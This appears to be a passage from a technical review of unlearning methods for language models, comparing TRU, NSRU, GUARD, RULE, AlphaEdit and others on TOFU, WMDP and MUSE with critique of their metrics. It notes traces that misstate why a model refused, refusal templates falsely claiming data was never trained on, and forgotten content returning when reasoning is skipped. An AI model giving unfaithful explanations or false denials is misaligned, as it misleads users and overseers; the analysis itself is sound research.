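Liao and colleagues object that none of this settles how far the forgetting should reach. A forget set is only a sample. If the aim is to remove hazardous biology, the model should also decline rewordings and translations of the training examples. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), therefore starts from two requirements for a replacement:

- *Specified scope:* the target must enable the model to distinguish questions that fall under the unlearning task from those that don't. Formally, two texts are equivalent under a task if they represent the same unit of knowledge, and the scope of a forget-set example is the set of all texts equivalent to it.
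- *Specified response:* the target must prescribe a coherent reply, such as a refusal with an explanation.

A refusal alone meets only the requirement about the response. To meet the other requirement, Liao and colleagues put a reasoning trace before the refusal. The trace works through what the user is asking and why the model should decline. They argue that a model that learns this reason along with the refusal should be able to apply it to questions it has never seen.

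Writing thousands of reasoning traces and refusals by hand would be too expensive, so the researchers had DeepSeek's reasoning model generate a trace and a refusal for each forget-set example. The prompt for TOFU states that the user's question contains "author profile" information and instructs the model to decline with a logical explanation, avoid any content mentioned in the question, and offer a constructive alternative. The prompts for other tasks are nearly identical, with "author profile" replaced by harmful biological information, harmful cyber information, a specific book or specific news. The researchers filtered out incomplete or unusually short traces and checked a random sample by hand for sensitive content.

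In one TOFU example, the question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The trace describes this as a biographical query, notes that the user may be doing research, and ends with a plan to refuse politely and steer towards literature in general. The reply contains a refusal to give author profiles and an offer of five other topics, including literary genres and book recommendations. A target for the running question would follow the same pattern, with a paragraph noting that a parent's profession is part of an author's profile, then a refusal and an offer to talk about books.

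The loss on these targets, averaged over the forget set, is

−log p(trace | x) − log p(refusal | trace, x)

Liao and colleagues added 0.1 times the gradient difference loss to this, so TRU uses all three terms of the general objective, with the trace and refusal together as y+. They kept the suppression because they doubted that a new response pattern alone would remove the old knowledge. Because the models don't normally reason before answering, Liao and colleagues also added tokens to the vocabulary to mark where the trace and the answer begin.

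The DeepSeek model gave each reply to a forget-set question three grades from 0 to 10, for avoiding discussion of the forbidden content, refusing clearly, and offering the user something constructive instead. The table lists the grades in that order and covers WMDP and the books part of MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is a suppression method that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a random direction.

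| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | zero on all three | zero on all three | 0.11 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.18 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 / 0.01 |
| RMU | 2.89 / 2.89 / 0.01 | 0.49 / 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| "I don't know" templates | 2.34 / 4.43 / 0.02 | 1.92 / 3.76 / 0.10 | 4.10 / 5.01 / 0.08 |
| TRU | 6.72 / 6.56 / 7.75 | 7.19 / 8.81 / 9.17 | 7.55 / 8.45 / 9.13 |

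TRU clearly makes a model do what its designers chose, and much more reliably than templates do. The size of its lead is less informative, because the grading instructions reward a constructive redirection, and the prompt used to generate TRU's targets included the same requirement. The avoidance grade is also odd, because the gradient difference model scored 0.00 for avoiding the content on both WMDP tests despite producing output like a row of slashes and asterisks, which discusses nothing. The judge seems to give low marks on every criterion to anything that isn't a decent refusal, so we can't tell from these grades how much hazardous knowledge remains.

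The DeepSeek model may also have favoured its own prose, since it both wrote the targets and graded the results. Liao and colleagues checked this on TOFU. When Qwen3-plus graded the results, TRU's average unlearning score fell only from 5.90 to 5.46, and targets written by two other models scored about as well as DeepSeek's. This is fairly good evidence against favouritism, though Qwen3-plus applied the same three criteria.

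The multiple-choice scores are closer together. After TRU, the model still answered 33% of the WMDP biology questions and 29% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. It scored 39% and 43% with templates, and about 24% and 25% with gradient difference, which is about what guessing would give. Liao and colleagues distrust this test because a broken model may pick the same letter every time. When they moved the correct option from A to D, the gradient difference model's error rate rose from 76% to 100%. That is a fair reason to ignore the gradient difference model's apparent success, but it doesn't explain why TRU's biology score is eight points above chance.

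They also present TRU as explainable, but the sample outputs call for some caution. Asked a one-line question about the significance of a "rescue system" for RNA viruses, the TRU model began its reasoning by stating that the user had shared "a detailed scientific text", which the user had not. WMDP's forget set consists of passages from papers, so the traces written for it refer to a text supplied by the user, and the model evidently learned to open the same way. The trace also cites "the user's instruction" to deny harmful information, but that instruction appeared only in the prompt used to generate the training data. The trace may still help the model decide when to refuse, as the researchers' ablation suggests, but it isn't a reliable account of why the model refused.

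### A statement of scope in place of a monologue

Ju and colleagues also explain the refusal, but shorten the explanation to a few sentences. Their method, null-space constrained response-specified unlearning (NSRU), also restricts the directions in which the weights can change, but its replacement response could be used without that restriction. Each replacement response y+ consists of a prefix r+ followed by an answer a+. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the prefix begins "The query asks for personal family-related information about an individual." It adds that such information should stay private and that a safe response would politely decline and turn to broader topics, which the answer then does.

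The prefix names the protected category and states what should happen, in about 30 words. It contains no simulated deliberation, guesses about who the user is or second thoughts. The training data therefore has less incidental material, such as TRU's phantom scientific text, for the model to copy. The model also gets less practice at working out borderline cases.

Ju and colleagues used ROUGE to compare each method's outputs with the chosen responses, penalising surplus words as well as missing ones. NSRU scored 0.48 and TRU 0.35 when the forget set was 5% of TOFU's author profiles, and both scored 0.36 at 10%. NSRU had trained on the same responses that served as the reference, so the comparison favours it, and the tie at 10% is a rather good result for TRU.

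Ju and colleagues also tried removing the prefix and training on the answer alone. The match with the chosen response fell from 0.48 to 0.008, close to the 0.000 from training with no replacement response. The missing prefix text can't explain a drop this large. In the published example, the answer makes up more than half of the target, so a model that reproduced only the answer would still score about 0.7. At 0.008, the model was hardly producing refusals at all, perhaps because the suppression term overwhelmed the shorter target at these settings. The result supports the paper's conclusion that explicit supervision is necessary, but it doesn't show that the prefix works by teaching the model what is in scope.

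### Models that reason before they answer

TRU adds reasoning traces to models that would otherwise answer directly. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 already write a chain of thought before every answer, and the fact they were meant to forget can appear there. A model might write that it recalls Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father being a civil engineer and then finish with "I don't know." Anyone who can read the reasoning would still learn the answer. Even if nobody reads it, a trace that contains the fact can lead the model back to stating it.

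Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, built a version of TOFU to study this. They needed realistic reasoning about authors who don't exist, so they first collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on equivalent questions about famous real authors. GPT-4o then imitated the style of those traces for the invented ones. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the questions, traces and answers, and compared three ways of teaching it to say "I don't know":

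- *Answer only:* a template replaces the final answer, and the original trace stays in place but doesn't count towards the loss.
- *Direct refusal:* a short statement of ignorance replaces the trace, and another replaces the answer.
- *Reasoned refusal:* GPT-4o writes a new trace that tries to work out the answer, hesitates and runs out of information, and a template follows.

For the running question, a reasoned refusal would consider who Hsiao Yun-Hwa is and whether the name offers any clue about the family, then end without an answer. One of the closing templates is "That hasn't been included in my training data," which is false because the model was trained on exactly that information. TRU's refusals are more honest in this respect, but they reveal that the model is withholding something. A developer has to choose between these kinds of refusal, and none of the scores in these papers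 measure honesty.

Yoon and colleagues scored utility, how thoroughly the final answer had changed, and how thoroughly the trace had changed when compared step by step. With 1% of the authors to forget, the results were:

| Replacement | Utility | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 0.6949 | 0.3433 | 0.4072 | 0.4818 |
| Answer only | 0.6790 | 0.9184 | 0.0816 | 0.5597 |
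| Reasoned refusal | 0.6037 | 0.6750 | 0.5347 | 0.6045 |

The answer-only version hid the final answer better than either alternative but left the reasoning almost unchanged. It would have ranked first if the evaluation had covered only final answers. The reasoned refusal does best on average because it is reasonably good at forgetting both the answer and the reasoning, although it has the lowest utility of the three.

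This advantage doesn't last as the forget set grows. At 5% of authors, the reasoned refusal and the answer-only version scored almost the same, 0.4758 and 0.4737. At 10%, the reasoned refusal scored 0.4002, lower than the 0.4547 for plain gradient ascent on the traces, which uses no replacement. One likely reason is that Yoon and colleagues reported each method at the last pass through the data before utility fell below 0.6. The reasoned refusal reached that limit after two passes at 1% and 5%, and after one at 10%, so it got less training than most of the other methods. Its weak forgetting at 10% may therefore result from how quickly it damages the rest of the model.

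The researchers also found that a replaced trace can block forgotten content in a way that users may be able to bypass. Some systems let an operator force a reasoning model to skip its reasoning or use a stock phrase about not needing to think much. Measured by word overlap, the direct refusal appeared to have removed the forgotten answers completely after four passes when the model reasoned normally, but much of the forgotten content came back when the researchers forced it to skip the reasoning.

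Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, agree that the replacement should cover both the reasoning and the answer, but they think it should start from the model's own words. They first let the model answer each forget-set question and disclose what it knows. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrites the reasoning trace, keeping its style and rhythm but replacing the protected facts with expressions of uncertainty, and adds a refusal at the end. They do this because a target that resembles the model's usual reasoning should require a smaller change to the model.

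Training has two stages. In the first, the model's weights stay frozen, and the researchers instead train a short series of artificial tokens, 16 or 48 of them in the best runs reported for two of the forget-set sizes, which they append to the question to steer the model towards the rewritten response. The loss on the forget set is

½ ℓ(trace) + ½ ℓ(answer)

where the answer part includes the marker that closes the reasoning. The equal split matters because traces are long. If a trace has 300 tokens and the answer 10, a simple average over tokens would give the answer only 3% of the weight. A second term keeps the steered model close to the original on retain-set questions. In the next stage, a low-rank adapter learns to reproduce the steered model's next-token probabilities without the artificial tokens, so the finished model needs nothing added to its input.

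On the 1% split of R-TOFU, with the same 8-billion-parameter model that Yoon and colleagues used, the results were:

| Method | Utility | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| R²MU | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| GUARD | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

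R²MU is a version of RMU for reasoning models, and it forgets considerably more than GUARD does. GUARD has the higher average across the four columns, 0.78 to 0.64, because of the last column, a score that Yan and colleagues devised. A reply scores zero if it is too short, highly repetitive or garbled, or if it lacks the marker that closes the reasoning. A language model grades the rest for natural reasoning and the absence of invented facts. Without that column, R²MU would lead by 0.84 to 0.73.

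Whether to include this score depends on what one wants from unlearning, but the failures it detects are real. When asked about an invented author's genre, the R²MU model produced a few broken phrases of reasoning and an empty answer, while the GUARD model reasoned briefly about the name and ended with "My databases don't cover that information." The score does not measure forgetting, because the judge never sees the correct answer. The original model gets 0.98 even though it still discloses nearly everything.

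The evidence that both parts of the response need a target is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the new score. When Yan and colleagues trained the steering tokens on the answer alone, trace forgetting was 0.14, and when they trained on the reasoning alone, answer forgetting was 0.36. On the same 5% split, the full method reached 0.62 for the trace and 0.84 for the answer. GUARD's trace forgetting score was still 0.60 when the forget set grew to 10%, while the score for reasoned refusals in Yoon and colleagues' tests had dropped to 0.18 at that size. The two papers used different training settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

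Rewriting has its own risks. In an audit of 400 rewritten responses, 28 needed manual review. Of these, 15 still leaked protected information and 16 contained unsupported inventions, with some containing both. Training on these responses would teach the model what it is supposed to forget, or a new falsehood. The choice of rewriter seems to matter less, since GUARD's average fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 when the model rewrote its own traces.

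Yan and colleagues also applied the method to harmful requests, using 230 unsafe traces that they elicited from the model and rewrote as refusals, which is close to ordinary safety training. The average score on three safety tests rose from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with 0.82 for R²MU and 0.70 for "I don't know" training. These tests favor a method that trains specified refusals, because they measure whether the model declines, not whether it has lost the knowledge.

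### Rewarding any acceptable refusal

All the methods so far except *Who's Harry Potter?* need a person or another model to write y+ before training. RULE, which stands for reinforcement unlearning, replaces the written response with a scoring rule. The model generates several replies to each question, the rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The developer still decides how the model should behave, but the model generates the wording.

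The method first needs a short period of ordinary refusal training. Without it, the model would almost never refuse a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, so all of its attempts would score badly and there would be nothing to reinforce. After this training, the model refuses too often, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues add "boundary questions". GPT-4o-mini writes these by replacing the name in a forget-set question with the name of someone the model may discuss. For example, a question about Stephen King becomes one about J.K. Rowling.

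The reward for a forget-set question is

α × [the reply matches a refusal pattern] + (1 − α) × [the reply mentions the protected name]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. For a boundary question it is

β × [the reply is not a refusal] + (1 − β) × [the reply overlaps enough with the original model's answer]

A further penalty keeps the model close to the version produced by the refusal training. Unlike a fixed template, this approach rewards the model for distinguishing between two nearly identical questions, which is what templates do worst.

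Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested RULE on RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people, and on MUSE. They report that RULE, using 12% of the forget set and a further 8% of synthetic boundary data, beat existing methods by up to 17.5% on forgetting and 16.3% on the naturalness of the replies. An automatic judge rated its replies to forget-set questions more than twice as helpful as those of a model with refusal training alone, and about equally readable and truthful. Needing only part of the forget set is a practical advantage, since a developer rarely has a complete list of what the model knows about somebody.

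Neither of the reward's two checks tests for the original answer, though. The reply "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer" still earns 1 − α because it mentions the name. A reply that matched a refusal pattern and then gave the profession would earn the full reward. In practice, the model starts from plain refusals and is unlikely to produce such replies, but the reward would not correct it if it did.

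## The case for limiting where the update can act

A replacement response specifies what the model should say about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, but many different changes to the weights would produce that answer. Some would leave the model's answers about other people alone, and others would make it refuse every question about anybody's father. Ju and colleagues argue that the training objective doesn't reliably determine which of these changes occurs. Even the retention loss rises only once the update has begun to damage the model's answers on the retention examples, so Ju and colleagues want to fix in advance the directions in which the weights can move.

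### Why a small update can do wide damage

At each token, a layer receives a list of numbers, the vector h, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Ju and colleagues used on TOFU, h has 4,096 numbers. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the output for an input h shifts by ΔWh. An update is local if ΔWh is large for forget-set inputs and close to zero for all others.

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect an update to affect only the forget set. One training step on a forget-set input h_f changes the weight matrix W by a multiple of δh_fᵀ, where δ is the output direction that lowers the loss. The output for any other input h_r then also shifts along δ, by an amount proportional to the dot product h_f · h_r, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. The vectors for questions about two different authors' fathers probably overlap a great deal.

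Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

Wh + (α/r) BAh

The matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers to r numbers, B expands them back to 4,096, and α scales the result. With r = 64, the rank in Ju and colleagues' main experiments, an adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

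A small r limits how many input directions the update can respond to, but not which ones. If r is 1, A is a single row a, and the update shifts the layer's output for every input by a multiple of the same vector B, in proportion to a · h. If a aligns with a component that all inputs share, this one row is enough to disturb every answer the model gives. *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2025) makes the same criticism of LoRA in ordinary fine-tuning, where it has no explicit mechanism for protecting what the model already knows.

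LoRA may still do less damage than full fine-tuning. Ju and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which LoRA caused less forgetting but also less learning. That tradeoff is bad for unlearning, where a weaker update also removes less. In their own experiments, retention barely changed between rank 8 and rank 128, although rank 128 has sixteen times as many trainable weights. Their method's other safeguards were in place throughout, so this doesn't show how plain LoRA would behave, but it suggests that the number of trainable weights isn't the main thing to control.

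### How NSRU restricts the update

Ju and colleagues' method, NSRU, puts adapters on the four attention matrices in each of the model's last 16 layers. These matrices control which earlier tokens a layer draws on and what it takes from them. Before any unlearning, the researchers run the model on retain-set examples and record one input vector per example at each adapted matrix. On TOFU, they use the whole retain split (3,800 questions when the model must forget 5% of the authors) and take the vector at each question's last token.

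They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions among these vectors. The first is the direction along which the vectors have the largest total squared length, called its energy. Each later direction has the most energy of those at right angles to all the earlier ones. For example, two retain inputs with three numbers each might be (3, 0.3, 0) and (3, −0.3, 0). Their energy is 9 + 9 = 18 along (1, 0, 0) and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 along (0, 1, 0), so the first direction holds 99% of the energy.

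NSRU computes up to 128 directions for each matrix and keeps the smallest number of them that together hold 90% of the energy in those 128. In the small example it would keep just (1, 0, 0). If the kept directions are the columns of a matrix U, the part of an input that lies outside them is

P⊥h = h − U(Uᵀh)

For the input (3, 0.3, 0) this is (0, 0.3, 0). This step is called "null-space projection" because P⊥ turns any vector made up entirely of kept directions into zero.

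Finally, the researchers train the adapters with the usual three-term objective, but each adapter receives P⊥h in place of h:

ΔW = (α/r) BAP⊥

Training changes A and B but leaves W and P⊥ fixed. The projection also affects the gradient for A, which contains P⊥h where plain LoRA would have h. Training therefore never moves A towards the protected directions, and the update needs no correction afterwards.

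A limit on the damage to any input follows directly. Let ‖BA‖ be the largest factor by which BA can lengthen a vector. Then

‖ΔWh‖ = (α/r) ‖BAP⊥h‖ ≤ (α/r) · ‖BA‖ · ‖P⊥h‖

If an input lies almost entirely within the protected directions, ‖P⊥h‖ is small and so is the shift, even if the input was not in the retain set. A retention loss offers no such assurance. The formula also implies that if P⊥h is zero for a forget-set input, unlearning is impossible, because no choice of A and B can change what the matrix does to that input.

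### When the restriction helps and when it backfires

Suppose that the retain input is (3, 0.3, 0), the protected direction is (1, 0, 0), and the model must shift its output for the forget input (2, 1, 1) by some vector b. The smallest unrestricted update that does this is

ΔW = b h_fᵀ / ‖h_f‖²

The update shifts the retain input by b(h_f · h_r) / ‖h_f‖² = (6.3/6)b = 1.05b. This is slightly more than it shifts the forget input, even though the update has rank one, the lowest possible.

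The projection sets the first number in both inputs to zero, so the forget input becomes (0, 1, 1) and the retain input becomes (0, 0.3, 0). The same formula gives 0.3/2, so the retain input shifts by only 0.15b, a seventh of its shift without the projection, while the forget input still shifts by b.

If the forget input is instead (2, 0.1, 0), it points in almost the same direction as the retain input. Without projection, the retain input shifts by (6.03/4.01)b, or about 1.5b. Projection reduces the forget input to (0, 0.1, 0), and the retain input then shifts by (0.03/0.01)b, or 3b.

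| Forget input | Retain shift, unprojected | Retain shift, projected | Size of update, unprojected | Size of update, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 1.05b | 0.15b | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0.1, 0) | 1.50b | 3.00b | 0.50 | 10.0 |

The last two columns, which give the norm of ΔW when b has length 1, explain the reversal. After projection, the update can act only on the small remainder of the forget input, so it must be 20 times larger to produce the same b. The retain input's remainder is three times as long as the forget input's, so its output shifts three times as far. The bound still holds, but it is useless here because ‖BA‖ has grown so much.

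Protecting the second direction as well would eliminate the retain input's shift, but it would also reduce the forget input to zero, so the model could no longer unlearn anything at this matrix. When two inputs barely differ, only a large linear update can treat them very differently. Neighbour questions are the most likely to produce such similar inputs, and they also most need protection. Training might find another matrix where the two questions are easier to separate, and the retention loss discourages very large side effects on the examples it covers. But the projection alone does not guarantee that the model will still answer questions about other authors' fathers.

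### What the protected directions miss

If the 90% threshold leaves 10% of the energy outside the protected directions, the unprotected part of an input is typically √0.1, or 32%, of its length, because energy is a squared length. For an adapter of a given size, the projection then lowers the bound only to about a third of its previous value. The unprotected part may be larger still, because the 90% refers only to the energy in the 128 directions that NSRU computes.

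The unprotected part may also matter most. In the small example, the retain inputs (3, 0.3, 0) and (3, −0.3, 0) differ only in their second number, which the threshold discards. NSRU doesn't subtract the average input before looking for directions, so whatever all the questions share counts towards the energy. If they share a lot, a few directions could reach 90% of the energy while leaving out much of what distinguishes one author from another.

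A stricter threshold would leave less room for the update. If the 3,800 retain inputs on TOFU are all linearly independent, they span 3,800 of the 4,096 available dimensions, and a true null space would leave only 296 for the update. NSRU protects at most 128 dimensions, about 3% of the total, so the update has plenty of room, but the space it acts in is only loosely a null space.

Another gap is that NSRU estimates the protected directions from one token position per example, but the adapters act at every token. On TOFU, that position is the last token of each question, and on WMDP it is the last token of each text. The choice for TOFU is sensible because the model predicts the first word of its reply there, and that word largely decides whether the reply is a refusal. But when the model has written "The father of [another author] is a" and must supply the profession, its input vectors come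 from a position that the estimate never included.

Ju and colleagues have some evidence that the protection carries over to other formats. They rewrote TOFU's retained material in forms such as multiple-choice and gap-filling questions, then tested the models on it. NSRU scored 0.56 on the multiple-choice version, compared with 0.39 for the best of the other unlearning methods. Without a score for the unmodified model, though, these figures show only that NSRU lost less than the others.

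The bound also applies to only one matrix at a time. When the adapters in one layer shift its output slightly, by d, the next layer receives h + d instead of h. Its frozen weights W then add a shift of Wd, which no projection restricts. The protected directions come from the unmodified model, so they don't account for d either. Across 16 consecutive adapted layers, these small shifts could add up or partly cancel, and the formula doesn't determine which.

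### AlphaEdit and the limits of a guarantee

The idea of projecting updates away from directions that matter comes from continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without losing old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) applied it to model editing. The method treats a matrix in the model's feed-forward layers as a store of facts. An input vector, the key, represents something like "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output, the value, represents "Paris". To edit a fact, the method computes an update that gives its key a new value.

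Earlier editing methods balanced this against a penalty for disturbing other facts, much as a retention loss does. AlphaEdit drops the penalty and relies on projection. The researchers collect keys for 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia and multiply the matrix of keys, K₀, by its own transpose. They then keep only the directions in which the result has an eigenvalue, a measure of energy, below 0.01. If P projects onto those directions, ΔPK₀ is practically zero, so

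(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the stored facts keep their values. The remaining objective is

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where K₁ and V₁ are the keys and new values for the current edits and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. An exact formula gives the solution, so AlphaEdit needs no gradual training at this step. P does not depend on the facts being edited, and one calculation serves for every later edit.

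AlphaEdit's rule is much stricter than NSRU's. It confines the update to directions that the sampled facts hardly use, while NSRU only excludes the ones they use most. NSRU also keeps its retention loss, which its ablation suggests is necessary, because utility fell to zero without it.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the model prefer the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, the standard method it modifies. Specificity, the share of related but unedited prompts on which the model still behaves correctly, was 67.9% for AlphaEdit and 51.6% for MEMIT. Projection clearly helped, but specificity had been 89.5% before editing, so the model still lost more than 21 points on closely related prompts despite a proof that preserved knowledge would not change. The proof covers only the sampled keys, so it doesn't protect a related prompt whose key has a component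 outside them. This is probably the same weakness as in the example with (2, 0.1, 0). On another dataset, whose unedited questions are less closely related to the edits, specificity did not fall.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these figures, then tested more edits and other models. On all four models they edited more than 2,000 times, the success rate dropped to 48–49% at 5,000 edits, which is about chance. They suggest that the available directions may have filled up. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-J, an older open model, which had returned to 98% after 10,000 edits. They leave open whether this recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The broader damage was more gradual, with Llama 3 8B's MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits.

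The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2 rescales each feed-forward layer's output before passing it on, so a shift calculated for the layer doesn't have the intended effect. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probability-based scores matched those in the original paper, though a fault in the published code may partly explain this.

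These results matter for unlearning because deletion requests keep arriving. Ju and colleagues tested one forget set at a time. NSRU's objective has no term like AlphaEdit's for preserving earlier edits, so a second round of NSRU would not automatically protect the refusals learned in the first.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used AlphaEdit for unlearning by making a refusal the replacement answer. They tested it on facts that Llama 2 7B already knew and on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented sales and employment contracts that they had first taught the model. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, so a good result is a low score on the forget set and a high score on the retain set.

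| Method | Known facts: forget | Known facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On general facts, AlphaEdit removed the most targeted knowledge and kept the most of the rest. On the contracts, it erased three quarters of what the model should have kept, and two methods without any projection retained far more. The contract questions closely resemble one another, so the result fits the argument that projection works poorly when inputs barely differ. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit may have protected the wrong directions, because it normally takes its protected keys from Wikipedia, which contains nothing about these invented contracts. NSRU avoids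 that problem by using the actual retain set, provided the developer has one.

### Other ways to contain the change

Xiong and Xie's OPLoRA is closer to NSRU in form, because it also puts a projection inside a LoRA adapter. It needs no retain set, because it takes the directions from the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition of W gives a ranked list of input directions that the matrix amplifies most, each paired with an output direction. OPLoRA removes the top k of both from the update:

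ΔW = P_L BAP_R

P_R removes the top input directions before the adapter, and P_L removes the top output directions after it. Xiong and Xie prove that the update then leaves the matrix's output unchanged for its k strongest input directions. They also show that removing only the output directions isn't enough, because a protected input could still pass through the update and add something new to the output.

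This assumes that a model's essential knowledge lies in the directions its weights amplify most. That is plausible, but a direction's strength in W is only indirect evidence that retained answers depend on it. A strong direction can rarely occur in the inputs for any retain-set question, and a weak one can carry the difference between two authors. NSRU takes its directions from inputs that the model actually receives, which better suits the aim of leaving particular answers unchanged.

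OPLoRA's measured gains are modest. Xiong and Xie trained Llama 2 7B on commonsense reasoning and tested it on mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. With k = 128, OPLoRA scored 29.9, 20.4 and 43.6, and plain LoRA scored 29.1, 20.2 and 43.1. The difference was larger after training on mathematics. Accuracy on one set of easy science questions was then 67.3% with OPLoRA and 62.2% with LoRA. The published comparisons don't include the model before fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much forgetting there was to prevent. None of these experiments involved unlearning, which conflicts much more with what a model already knows.

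*Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for nearly the opposite purpose. Its geometric unlearning method collects the model's internal vectors on prompts it already answers by refusing or expressing uncertainty, and finds the main directions among them. Four directions explain about 60% of the variation. Training then pulls the vectors around a protected name towards the average of these refusal vectors and penalises any part that lies outside the refusal directions. The projection defines where the vectors for forget-set inputs should end up, but does not restrict how the weights change.

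To limit side effects, Tan and colleagues apply the pull only to a short window of tokens around the name and, in the main version, only to the outputs of the last two layers. They also train the new model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of the original on all tokens outside the window, and on invented prompts about other people, including some whose names resemble the protected one. With 10% of TOFU's authors to forget, utility on Llama 2 7B fell only from 0.623 to 0.598. However, extraction strength was 0.114, so the model could still complete more of the original answers than under several rival methods.

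Tan and colleagues' training curves illustrate Ju and colleagues' complaint about penalties. With a larger forget set from a benchmark of personal information, accuracy on retained questions dropped in the early rounds and then partly recovered. Tan and colleagues explain that the corrective gradient became strong only after the new model had drifted away from the frozen copy. A projection, by contrast, restricts the update from the first step. But Tan and colleagues' method needs no real retain data, which is an advantage when the training data are private or no longer available.

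### NSRU's results

Ju and colleagues compared NSRU with five other methods on TOFU. The table shows the results for forgetting 5% of the authors, with ROUGE measured on the retain set. TRU is Liao and colleagues' targeted reasoning unlearning.

| Method | Extraction strength | Retain ROUGE | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
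| Gradient difference | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.096 |
| TRU | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.485 |
| NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 |

NSRU is the only method that blocked the original answers while keeping nearly all the other answers intact. When it was used to forget 10% of the authors, its retain ROUGE was 0.964 and its utility was 0.674. Its forget quality was far below the 0.05 threshold, but that metric measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the data, and a model that answers with a set refusal can hardly do so.

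NSRU's retain ROUGE score is slightly inflated because the retention loss trains on the same retain split used for the test questions. More importantly, the projection doesn't account for most of the lead over TRU, since NSRU still scored 0.90 without it. Utility was also higher after unlearning than before, although retain ROUGE fell slightly, so the gain must come from other parts of the utility score. Extra training on the retain set may explain some of it.

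The WMDP results look even more one-sided. All scores are percentages, and "related subjects" are the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material.

| Method | Biology: hazardous | Biology: MMLU | Biology: related subjects | Cyber: hazardous | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.6 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| Gradient difference | 24.0 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
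| NPO | 24.7 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 24.9 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| RMU | 24.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| TRU | 26.2 | 28.0 | 32.7 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| NSRU | 27.3 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 27.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |

NSRU brought the model's score on hazardous biology close to chance and lowered its MMLU score by only about one point. Every other method nearly destroyed the model's general knowledge. If unrestricted updates caused that damage, there is strong reason to restrict them.

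### Are the other methods really that bad?

The result for RMU can be checked, because Li and colleagues introduced that method in the WMDP paper and tested it on the same model, Zephyr-7B-beta. If h(x) is the original model's internal vector for a text x at one chosen layer and h′(x) is the new model's, RMU minimises

‖h′(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

where x_f is a hazardous text, x_r is an ordinary one from Wikipedia, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The vectors for hazardous text turn into noise, and those for ordinary text should stay where they were. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change, so RMU also limits where the update acts, but by layer and not by direction.

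Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1%, but in Ju and colleagues' experiments the score fell from 57.7% to 23.0%.

| RMU on Zephyr-7B-beta | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Ju and colleagues, biology run | 24.7 | – | 23.0 |
| Ju and colleagues, cybersecurity run | – | 26.6 | 23.0 |

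A gap of 34 points is too large to come from small differences in testing, since the two papers report very similar results for the model before unlearning. RMU most likely broke the model altogether in Ju and colleagues' experiments. Their RMU models for biology and cybersecurity and their gradient ascent model for cybersecurity all have the same MMLU score, 22.95%. Three separately trained models would be unlikely to match to the second decimal place unless they all answered every question with the same letter. Their score would then be the share of questions for which that letter is correct.

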